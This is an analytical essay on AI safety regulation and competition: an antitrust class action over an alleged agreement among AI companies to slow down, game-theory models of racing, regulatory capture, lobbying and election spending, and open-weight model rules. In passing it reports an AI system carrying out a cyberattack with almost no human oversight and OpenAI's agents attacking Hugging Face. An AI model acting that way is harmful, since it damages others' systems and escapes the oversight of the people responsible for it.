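Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court on 18 September, and want to represent all paying US subscribers. They allege that the companies made their agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it. They also cite the employees' July statement as earlier coordination.

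The plaintiffs do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption. They also accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They object to a collective decision, arguing that antitrust law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the holding of *Professional Engineers*, and the plaintiffs have a strong case if the companies did make such an agreement.

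Proving the agreement will be harder. Four executives who publicly support the same idea may not have promised each other anything, especially when part of the idea is a request for legislation. Altman's statement that progress should be slower helps the plaintiffs, but Musk's doubt that research would slow does not. The plaintiffs also have to show that their subscriptions improved less than they otherwise would have. The clearest delay so far is Anthropic's postponement of a training run, but the plaintiffs say they accept such a delay if a company decides on it alone.

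SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to rely on an arbitration clause. The judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

### When companies would slow down without an agreement

Companies might slow down without an agreement, because a disaster would ruin them too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-maximising companies would do so. In their model, each company chooses at every moment a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster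 that would permanently end their profits. They run no risk if they both start level with safety and advance at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

A company's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival races. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at half the top speed, and the risk is the same however far the leading company is ahead of safety. If two companies are level, their profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both only keep pace with safety.

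| Annual risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Lasting outcome between level companies | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Between the two limits |
| Above 10% | Pacing | Above (1 − *g*)α |

Below 5%, the extra growth from racing is worth more to the companies than the safety they give up, so neither would stay at the slower speed. Above 5%, both earn more by going slower. They don't need a contract, because each can stay slow as long as the other does and threaten to race if the other speeds up.

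When the risk is between 5% and 10%, racing remains possible because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the risk is 7% and a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the safe speed, it gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth to avoid a 7% risk, and only until the rival catches up and passes the safety level. So the leader races too, although both companies would be better off if both slowed down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that slows first against such a rival ends up only about 1.5% worse off than one that races at once, but this is enough to make it race. Above 10%, a leader does better by slowing down even while its rival races, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

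Even in the pacing outcome, a company that starts behind races until it catches up, and the leader eventually waits for it. The leader waits only if safety is not too far behind, since otherwise the wait would be too long. This kind of pacing closes the gap between leader and follower, which an equal slowdown would preserve.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress for six months, it can race at full speed while its rival goes at half speed, and come out three months ahead before the rival responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten that period, so besides checking safety practices, they might help companies trust each other. They would have to be careful about antitrust law, because competitors should not privately exchange information about their capabilities and release plans. Reporting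 to the government or the public would be safer.

If companies slow down only because they are watching each other, a court would have trouble objecting, since there is no agreement. When the risk is in the middle range, however, watching each other can just as easily keep them racing. Each company needs to be convinced that the others will slow down, and the simplest way is for them to tell each other, as the subscribers say they did. An antitrust waiver could make the most difference in this range. If the risk is lower, permission to talk would not be enough, because each company would still gain by racing.

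The model leaves out the fact that there are more than two leading companies and that they disagree about the risk. A company whose head thinks the danger is negligible will race whatever the true risk is. The companies in the model also care only about their own profits. With a 4% annual risk of disaster, both race, though the people who would suffer might well want them to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that counted such losses would slow down more readily. Self-interested companies can therefore slow down too little for the public's safety, even though antitrust enforcers reasonably worry about them slowing down too much.

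### Private agreements and public rules

The objection is legally strongest when the leaders agree to limit their own training or rate of progress. But such an agreement would do more economic harm to customers than to smaller developers, because companies outside a cartel usually gain when it cuts its output. If four leaders slowed down and Cohere did not, Cohere would catch up. Frosst's complaint that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the leaders therefore holds only if the followers have to slow down as well. That could happen if the leaders also controlled something the followers need, such as a safety certificate that large customers insist on.

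A law that slowed everyone would avoid the antitrust problem but could be worse for companies behind the leaders, because it would bind even those that never agreed to it. Customers would lose the same improvements as under an equally strict private agreement. But legislators may weigh those losses against the safety of bystanders, while under *Professional Engineers*, judges may not do so for private companies. Legislators can also limit the damage to competition, for instance by restricting only models above the leaders' present level, which leaders negotiating among themselves would have little reason to do.

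Ferguson's suspicion makes most sense when companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since regulation can keep out entrants while the exemption lets incumbents coordinate. But one can replace the other as a way to slow development. If Congress limits the pace by law, companies do not need an exemption to agree on a limit themselves.

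## Whether leading companies use safety rules to shut out rivals

Ferguson's suspicion comes from an old idea in economics that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Ng and LeCun accuse the leading AI companies of wanting safety rules for this reason, which they call regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from an industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies lobbied for.

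The definition also covers companies that use their influence to weaken or block a good law. Ng and LeCun mean the narrower, classic case, in which established companies support strict rules to keep others out of the market.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic case that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Governments, unlike companies, can compel people, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, control entry, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Stigler thought an industry with enough influence would usually prefer control over entry to cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share. For example, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have done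 as well with half that sum in cash, but only if they could have kept new refineries from claiming a share.

One of Stigler's examples of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where trains mostly made long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better. Damage to weak roads is a legitimate public concern, so Stigler's data show that regulators responded to more than the railways' interests.

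A retrospective in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses of Stigler's article, the first being that he overclaims. Stigler also observed that small companies tend to have more influence in politics than in the market, which fits AI law better than his main thesis does. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. California's and New York's exemptions for small AI developers follow the same pattern.

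Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant company gains from a rule that makes everyone's production more expensive. Selling below cost until competitors give up, an older tactic, loses the dominant company money at first and may never pay off. Raising competitors' costs is cheaper, and the dominant company profits immediately, even if no rival closes, because rivals produce less and the market price rises. Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

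The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant company's own average cost. In their model, this happens when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η))

where ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in what it costs rivals to produce one more unit, σ is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, and η measures how strongly rivals do. Suppose the dominant company has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. The right-hand side is then 0.44. If a rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit, the dominant company gains as long as the rule adds less than 44 cents to its own.

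A disclosure law that applies mainly to companies with over $500 million in revenue raises the leader's costs and leaves a small rival's almost unchanged. Under the model, a leader has no reason to want such a law as protection from start-ups, but it might still want one as protection from another large company that has spent less on safety.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how self-interest and principle can support the same rule. He was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for another federal agency. He was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because customers can't buy alcohol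 legally that day. Regulators are content too, because the laws are easy to administer.

The Baptists and the bootleggers do not need to agree to work together, and they may despise each other. In the AI debate, the academics and campaigners who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and companies that expect to profit from strict rules would be the bootleggers. The coalition against regulation looks similarly mixed, since some members sincerely believe in open research and free enterprise, while others own companies or funds that the rules would cost money. Showing that some people on one side have a financial interest therefore does little to settle the dispute.

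### Accusations and replies

LeCun made the charge to the Financial Times shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He said regulating AI research could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that thought only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. People who think this way may well be sincere about safety.

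By November 2025, LeCun was accusing companies like Anthropic of bad faith. After Anthropic reported a large cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI system with almost no human oversight, US senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. LeCun replied that such companies were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The attack on Hugging Face eight months later made the danger hard to dismiss, but it does not clear Anthropic of the charge, because a company can exaggerate a real danger.

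In his November 2026 post, LeCun added that Amodei had left OpenAI because he would not have control there. According to NDTV, Amodei says he left because he and his future co-founders had strong convictions about how powerful AI models would become and what would follow, but neither man can prove what Amodei's motives were in 2020.

Ng gives the most concrete account of the motive. According to NDTV Profit, he said in New Delhi that a company that has spent billions training models finds it "really annoying" if someone else publishes one that anybody can use for free. Whether proposed rules threaten such models depends on their provisions on open weights.

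Investors have made this accusation too. At a conference in September 2023, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" He had once backed Tropos Networks, whose equipment let cities offer free wireless internet downtown. When Philadelphia tried it, he said, Verizon and Comcast had lobbyists push bills through the state legislature to protect them from such competition. He thought AI companies were spreading a negative message about open-source models because those models were their biggest threat. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI, credits Silicon Valley’s success*, reports the talk and a warning from Marc Andreessen of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz about a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

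Mollman points out that venture capitalists gain if the start-ups they own can challenge the leaders. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun. Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, is harder to dismiss on these grounds because he has invested in Anthropic and would profit if rules protected it. Yet in September 2026 he warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favoured could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026).

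The accused companies deny that they want to shut out rivals. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still need to "comply with things". Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported exempting small companies from S.B. 53. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that safety testing should be compulsory for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", as quoted in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power*.

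Amodei's reply about the exemption is stronger than Altman's because anyone can check it against the law. Amodei's proposal on testing leaves more room for doubt, since a rule that applies equally to every capable model can still be much harder for some developers to meet.

### What the companies supported and opposed

If the leading companies wanted rules mainly to keep out new competitors, we would expect them to have supported the strictest bills and resisted exemptions for small companies. We would expect the companies behind them, and investors in start-ups, to have opposed those bills. The table shows the positions of four developers and Andreessen Horowitz on the main American measures, including pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law.

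| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed 2024) | S.B. 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, preferring federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Supported the signed version but wanted a federal law | In favour |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed before it passed | A co-founder called an early version too broad; the company supported the signed one | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws; wants a strong federal law |
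| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse; trade groups it belongs to opposed | No prominent position | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | Belongs to an alliance that advertised against it | In favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Objected to a state regulating AI development | Funded a campaign against its sponsor | In favour |

S.B. 1047 is the best test because it had the heaviest requirements of these bills. OpenAI, clearly the leader in 2024, opposed it, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic came to view it favorably only after legislators removed some of the provisions it disliked. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was then behind the leaders. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the charge, but the leading companies' behavior was nearly the opposite of what it implies.

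Ng could reply that no company wants a rule that is expensive for itself, and that leaders support only rules that cost their rivals more. That is a fair reading of Salop and Scheffman, and it fits S.B. 53 better. Anthropic already published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a law requiring such plans cost it very little. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to match them while it avoids spending more. But the competitors with the most to change under S.B. 53 were other large companies, because the law does not require start-ups to have a plan. Anthropic may therefore have gained an advantage over Meta or xAI, but it gained little protection from entrants.

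OpenAI has changed its position on regulation repeatedly. It advocated licensing in 2023 and opposed S.B. 1047 a year later. By June 2026 it wanted regulation only at the federal level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). On 9 September its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four pending California bills. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a hostile account, treats the essay as an attempt at regulatory capture. The timing gives that reading some support, since OpenAI had a much larger business to protect in 2026 than in 2024. But the essay appeared two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when any company in its position would have wanted to look willing to accept oversight.

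Support for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, is poor evidence of a plan to exclude start-ups. Fifty different state laws would be hardest on companies with the fewest lawyers, so a single national law should help small developers most. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for overriding state laws. Sacks argued more generally that 50 sets of state rules threatened innovation and America's lead in AI, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). However, under the framework states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and its main principles concerned matters such as children, electricity prices and copyright. If Congress had overridden the state laws on those terms, the largest developers would have had fewer safety duties. A critic could call that capture too,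 but it would involve weakening safety rules, not using them to shut out rivals.

The companies that want federal law to override state AI laws have mostly been losing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the House bill closest to the industry's aim, announced that the bill would leave stronger state protections in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

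### Where the money went

Political spending is harder to fake than a statement of principle. The next table lists the main recorded sums. The lobbying figures cover all of a company's lobbying, which for Google and Meta includes privacy, taxes and many other issues besides AI.

| | Federal lobbying | Elections of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.6 million, January to September 2026 | About $40 million to Public First, which wants stricter rules |
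| OpenAI | $3.8 million, January to September 2026 | Its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones |
| Google | Over $3 million in a typical quarter | Donations to both parties through a corporate committee |
| Meta | $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone | $65 million announced for state races |
| Andreessen Horowitz | | About $100 million to Leading the Future |

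Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI but much less than the older technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's parent Alphabet had 88 federal lobbyists in early 2026 and Meta had 86. The 2026 lobbying totals combine half-year figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google's figure comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and Meta's from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

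Lobbying totals do not show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation. OpenAI lobbied on subjects including security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as asking for government support.

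Election money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, backs candidates who want light federal rules to replace state laws. The Los Angeles Times traced $25 million of its funding to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million to a large venture firm with a stake in OpenAI, evidently Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, though its policy chief reportedly helped conceive the idea. Meta has its own committees for state elections, and *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the amounts.

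On the other side, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. In the end, Public First spent more than $63 million on the elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was wrong when he told reporters in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation.

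The two networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Leading the Future had argued his bill would slow American progress and help China. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Scott Wiener, the author of S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53, won his race in November with Public First's help. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports these results and says that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested the campaign against Bores.

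Leading companies that wanted a common barrier against new entrants would be unlikely to fund opposite sides of the same election. Up to mid-2026, one leader asked for moderately stricter rules, while most of the others and their investors tried to prevent them. Ng's charge fits Anthropic best, and OpenAI before 2024 and after August 2026, but not Google or Meta, the largest incumbents. If OpenAI and Anthropic support the same federal law, the charge will become more plausible, and the text of that law will matter more than what either company supported before.

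### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion from 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most interviewees were American, and they included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what the public should want from AI regulation, what companies wanted, and how companies were trying to get it.

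Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting them. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The second reason is still a good one at the frontier, but the first no longer applies because the leading developers now have large revenues. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

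They worried much more about how companies shape what officials think than about money. The interviews most often identified these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that need computing power |
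| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to technical experts and famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. The interviews took place before the election spending of 2026, and people interviewed now would probably express more concern about this channel.

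In several of the examples, companies wanted weaker rules. One congressional staffer reported that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Companies behind the leaders also lobbied. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. Such an exemption can help competition and still be regulatory capture if it frees a company from a duty the public needs it to have.

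The study used a small, non-random sample and measured what well-informed people believed rather than what companies intended. But the researchers deliberately invited people with different ideological backgrounds, and the companies' conduct over S.B. 1047 later that year supported the experts' views.

### When motive and effect come apart

A safety rule can be good even if leading companies support it to shut out rivals. Malone News describes how the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 to win back customers in European countries that had restricted American meat. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers objected mainly to paying for it, and they persuaded Congress to keep funding it with taxes. Malone News cites the economist Patrick Newman, who emphasises that the law also imposed compliance requirements on their smaller competitors. The packers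 were certainly acting in their own interest, but judging whether the benefit to people who ate the meat justified the harm to small packers requires evidence about the meat itself.

A sincere proposal can damage competition as much as a cynical one. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's views on Stigler, including two examples of rules that may be good on balance. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 made banking safer but led many smaller banks to leave the market. Nobody needs to have planned these results, and Amodei may likewise be entirely sincere about embedded evaluators, despite what they would cost a small developer.

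In November 2023 Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. To show that a particular rule is capture, a critic would have to show that companies influenced it and that the public would be better off without it. Ng and LeCun argue mostly about the companies' influence. They think the public would be better off without such rules because they consider the danger small, so someone who takes the danger seriously could accept everything they say about the companies' motives and still want a safety rule.

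### Rules that are harder to abuse

Stigler's argument is a reason to look first at who can refuse entry. Nobody has that power under a disclosure rule, but an approval rule gives it to an agency, which companies can then lobby case by case, as the airlines could with the Civil Aeronautics Board. A legislator who thinks approval is necessary can limit the danger by writing objective criteria into the law, letting rejected developers appeal to a court, and keeping the applicant's competitors off any panel that advises on the decision.

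The same concern applies to technical standards, because legislators often leave the details to outside bodies, where large companies can afford to send more people. Wei and colleagues recommend building up expertise in government and giving independent groups access before a bill is drafted, since the first draft determines much of what follows. They also suggest stricter limits on officials who leave to work for the industry. Most of their interviewees doubted that publishing records of lobbyists' meetings would be enough by itself.

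A law should require more than the leading companies already do. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system to a customer who would find it costly to switch. The company can meet the visible requirements, such as documentation, and separately decide how much to spend on preventing harm. Regulators can punish it only if someone finds evidence. A customer who is stuck with the product has little reason to look for evidence, so the company does only what it must to meet the visible requirements.

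In the paper's worked example, a product causes harm 60% of the time if the company does nothing to prevent it. When customers find it hard to switch products and there are no independent audits, the figure is 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so only the direction of the changes is meaningful. Easier switching is especially attractive because it also helps entrants win customers from the leaders. Independent audits are expensive for a small company, but the government could pay for them, as it did for meat inspection, or require them only of large developers.

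A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 took the latter course. It would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date is a sensible answer to Yandle's observation that companies defend the rules that protect them, because those companies would have to persuade Congress again. But it could also weaken safety, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a minority could let a useful rule lapse by withholding its votes.

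## Restrictions on open-weight models

Ng's most specific accusation is that the leading AI companies want rules that would eliminate free competitors. A safety rule could harm competition more in open-weight models than anywhere else in the market, because many small companies depend on models published by others, and a developer cannot carry out some ordinary safety duties once its model's weights are public.

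### How free models create competition

Building on an open-weight model can help a new entrant compete with leading AI developers. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a model it said performed comparably to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). By July SpaceX was planning to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

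Open-weight models also put pressure on the prices of closed models. Only Anthropic and its chosen partners can sell access to Claude, which is closed, but anyone with servers can sell access to an open model such as Kimi. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price of open models towards the cost of computing. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a task that takes $1 of computing, and an open model does it nearly as well. The open model's hosts will undercut each other until they charge little more than $1. The closed developer then has to lower its price or offer something worth the extra $9.

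In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, which is a word or part of a word (Uren, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026). In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Worldwide, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one September week, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

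OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. It attracts developers who like to switch between models, and it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run open models on their own machines. Airbnb, one of the chairs' three case studies, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support but says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India. The survey that put open-weight models at over a third of the AI text large companies process is probably a better guide, and even that share is enough to limit what closed developers can charge.

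The best open models are also close substitutes for closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks the gap between the two on a fixed benchmark, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Anthropic released it. Most of the other open models he examined were two to six months behind.

This competition depends on companies choosing to publish their weights, and they can stop. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, released in April 2026. The House chairs concluded that America has no open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, which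 attracts customers to open weights but also worries safety researchers.

### Rules that end open release without banning it

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, cut off customers and fix faults for all users at once. It loses these abilities when it publishes the weights. If a law requires developers to monitor users, withdraw dangerous models or take responsibility for modified versions, they can comply only by not publishing the weights, even if the law doesn't mention open-weight models.

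The first version of California's S.B. 1047, from February 2024, came close to ruling out open-weight releases of the models it covered. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, including copies and derivative models. The text did not clearly exclude copies downloaded by other people, which developers cannot switch off. The bill would also have held developers responsible for derivative models, however much someone else had changed them.

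Legislators amended both clauses. In June 2024 they limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controls, which removed the problem for published weights. They also decided that someone who fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data) with at least a quarter of the original computing power would become responsible for the result. By August they had replaced that fraction with fixed thresholds of 3 × 10^25 calculations and $10 million. Anyone who exceeded both thresholds when fine-tuning a covered model would count as the developer of a new one.

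The second amendment solved less than the first, because removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million. The original developer would have stayed responsible for the cheap changes most likely to make a model dangerous. The final bill required "reasonable care" to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable disasters. A developer could have shown this by testing the model with its safeguards removed and finding that it gave an attacker little help. If the tests had gone badly, publishing the weights would have been legally very risky.

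The amended bill would have placed a fairly light burden on new entrants. A start-up that spent $1 million adapting someone else's model would have had no duties as a developer, and the bill would have covered no open-weight model then available. The largest prominent one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train, well below the bill's threshold of 10^26. The risk to start-ups was losing the supply of stronger open models later.

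CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that members of Congress again proposed a mandatory kill switch for AI models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If their proposal leaves out the first amendment California made, it will repeat California's original mistake.

### The case for openness

Ng objected to this kind of rule well before S.B. 1047. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he asked governments not to outlaw the open release of advanced AI or make it impractical. He criticised the draft EU AI Act for imposing reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those who planned to publish their models. He argued that AI, like electricity, has far more good uses than bad, and that most countries would find it harder to catch up if regulation slowed the spread of AI software.

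LeCun's argument is partly about who controls information. He told a conference in Geneva in July 2025 that the biggest danger of AI is that it will mediate every digital interaction, so people need a variety of systems to choose from, as they do with newspapers. He also thought that closing off research would not keep it from rivals abroad. "They'll still get access—just with a delay," he said, according to Observer. But a delay can be valuable for safety. If defenders get a model for finding software flaws six months before attackers do, they can use that time to repair the flaws it finds.

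The dispute became much more heated in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers for distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights, appeared on 24 July with the backing of about two dozen companies and groups. More than 50 companies had backed it by 28 July, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026), and Microsoft closed the list of signatories at over 270.

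The signatories told policymakers that open weights let start-ups build products without training a model, create competition in chips and cloud services as well as in models, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nearly 200 start-ups wrote directly to President Trump to oppose a ban on Chinese models. Suhail Doshi, a founder of one of the start-ups, predicted that a ban would immediately ruin hundreds of companies and benefit Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source* (2026).

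Many of the letter's signatories are large companies. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out servers, and both gain when customers save money on models and spend it on computing. OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it among the opponents of open models two days before the letter appeared. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

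### Weights that nobody can recall

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. According to NDTV, the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that users can remove the safeguards more easily, nobody can recall the weights, and misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent. Both sides largely accept these facts but disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access.

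Hugging Face gave defenders of open models a good example when it said publicly that it had to use a Chinese open-source model against OpenAI's agents because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. But software companies can repair a flaw within days, and the balance between attack and defence may be very different in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

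On 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal, and would not protect anyone from terrorists or hostile governments.

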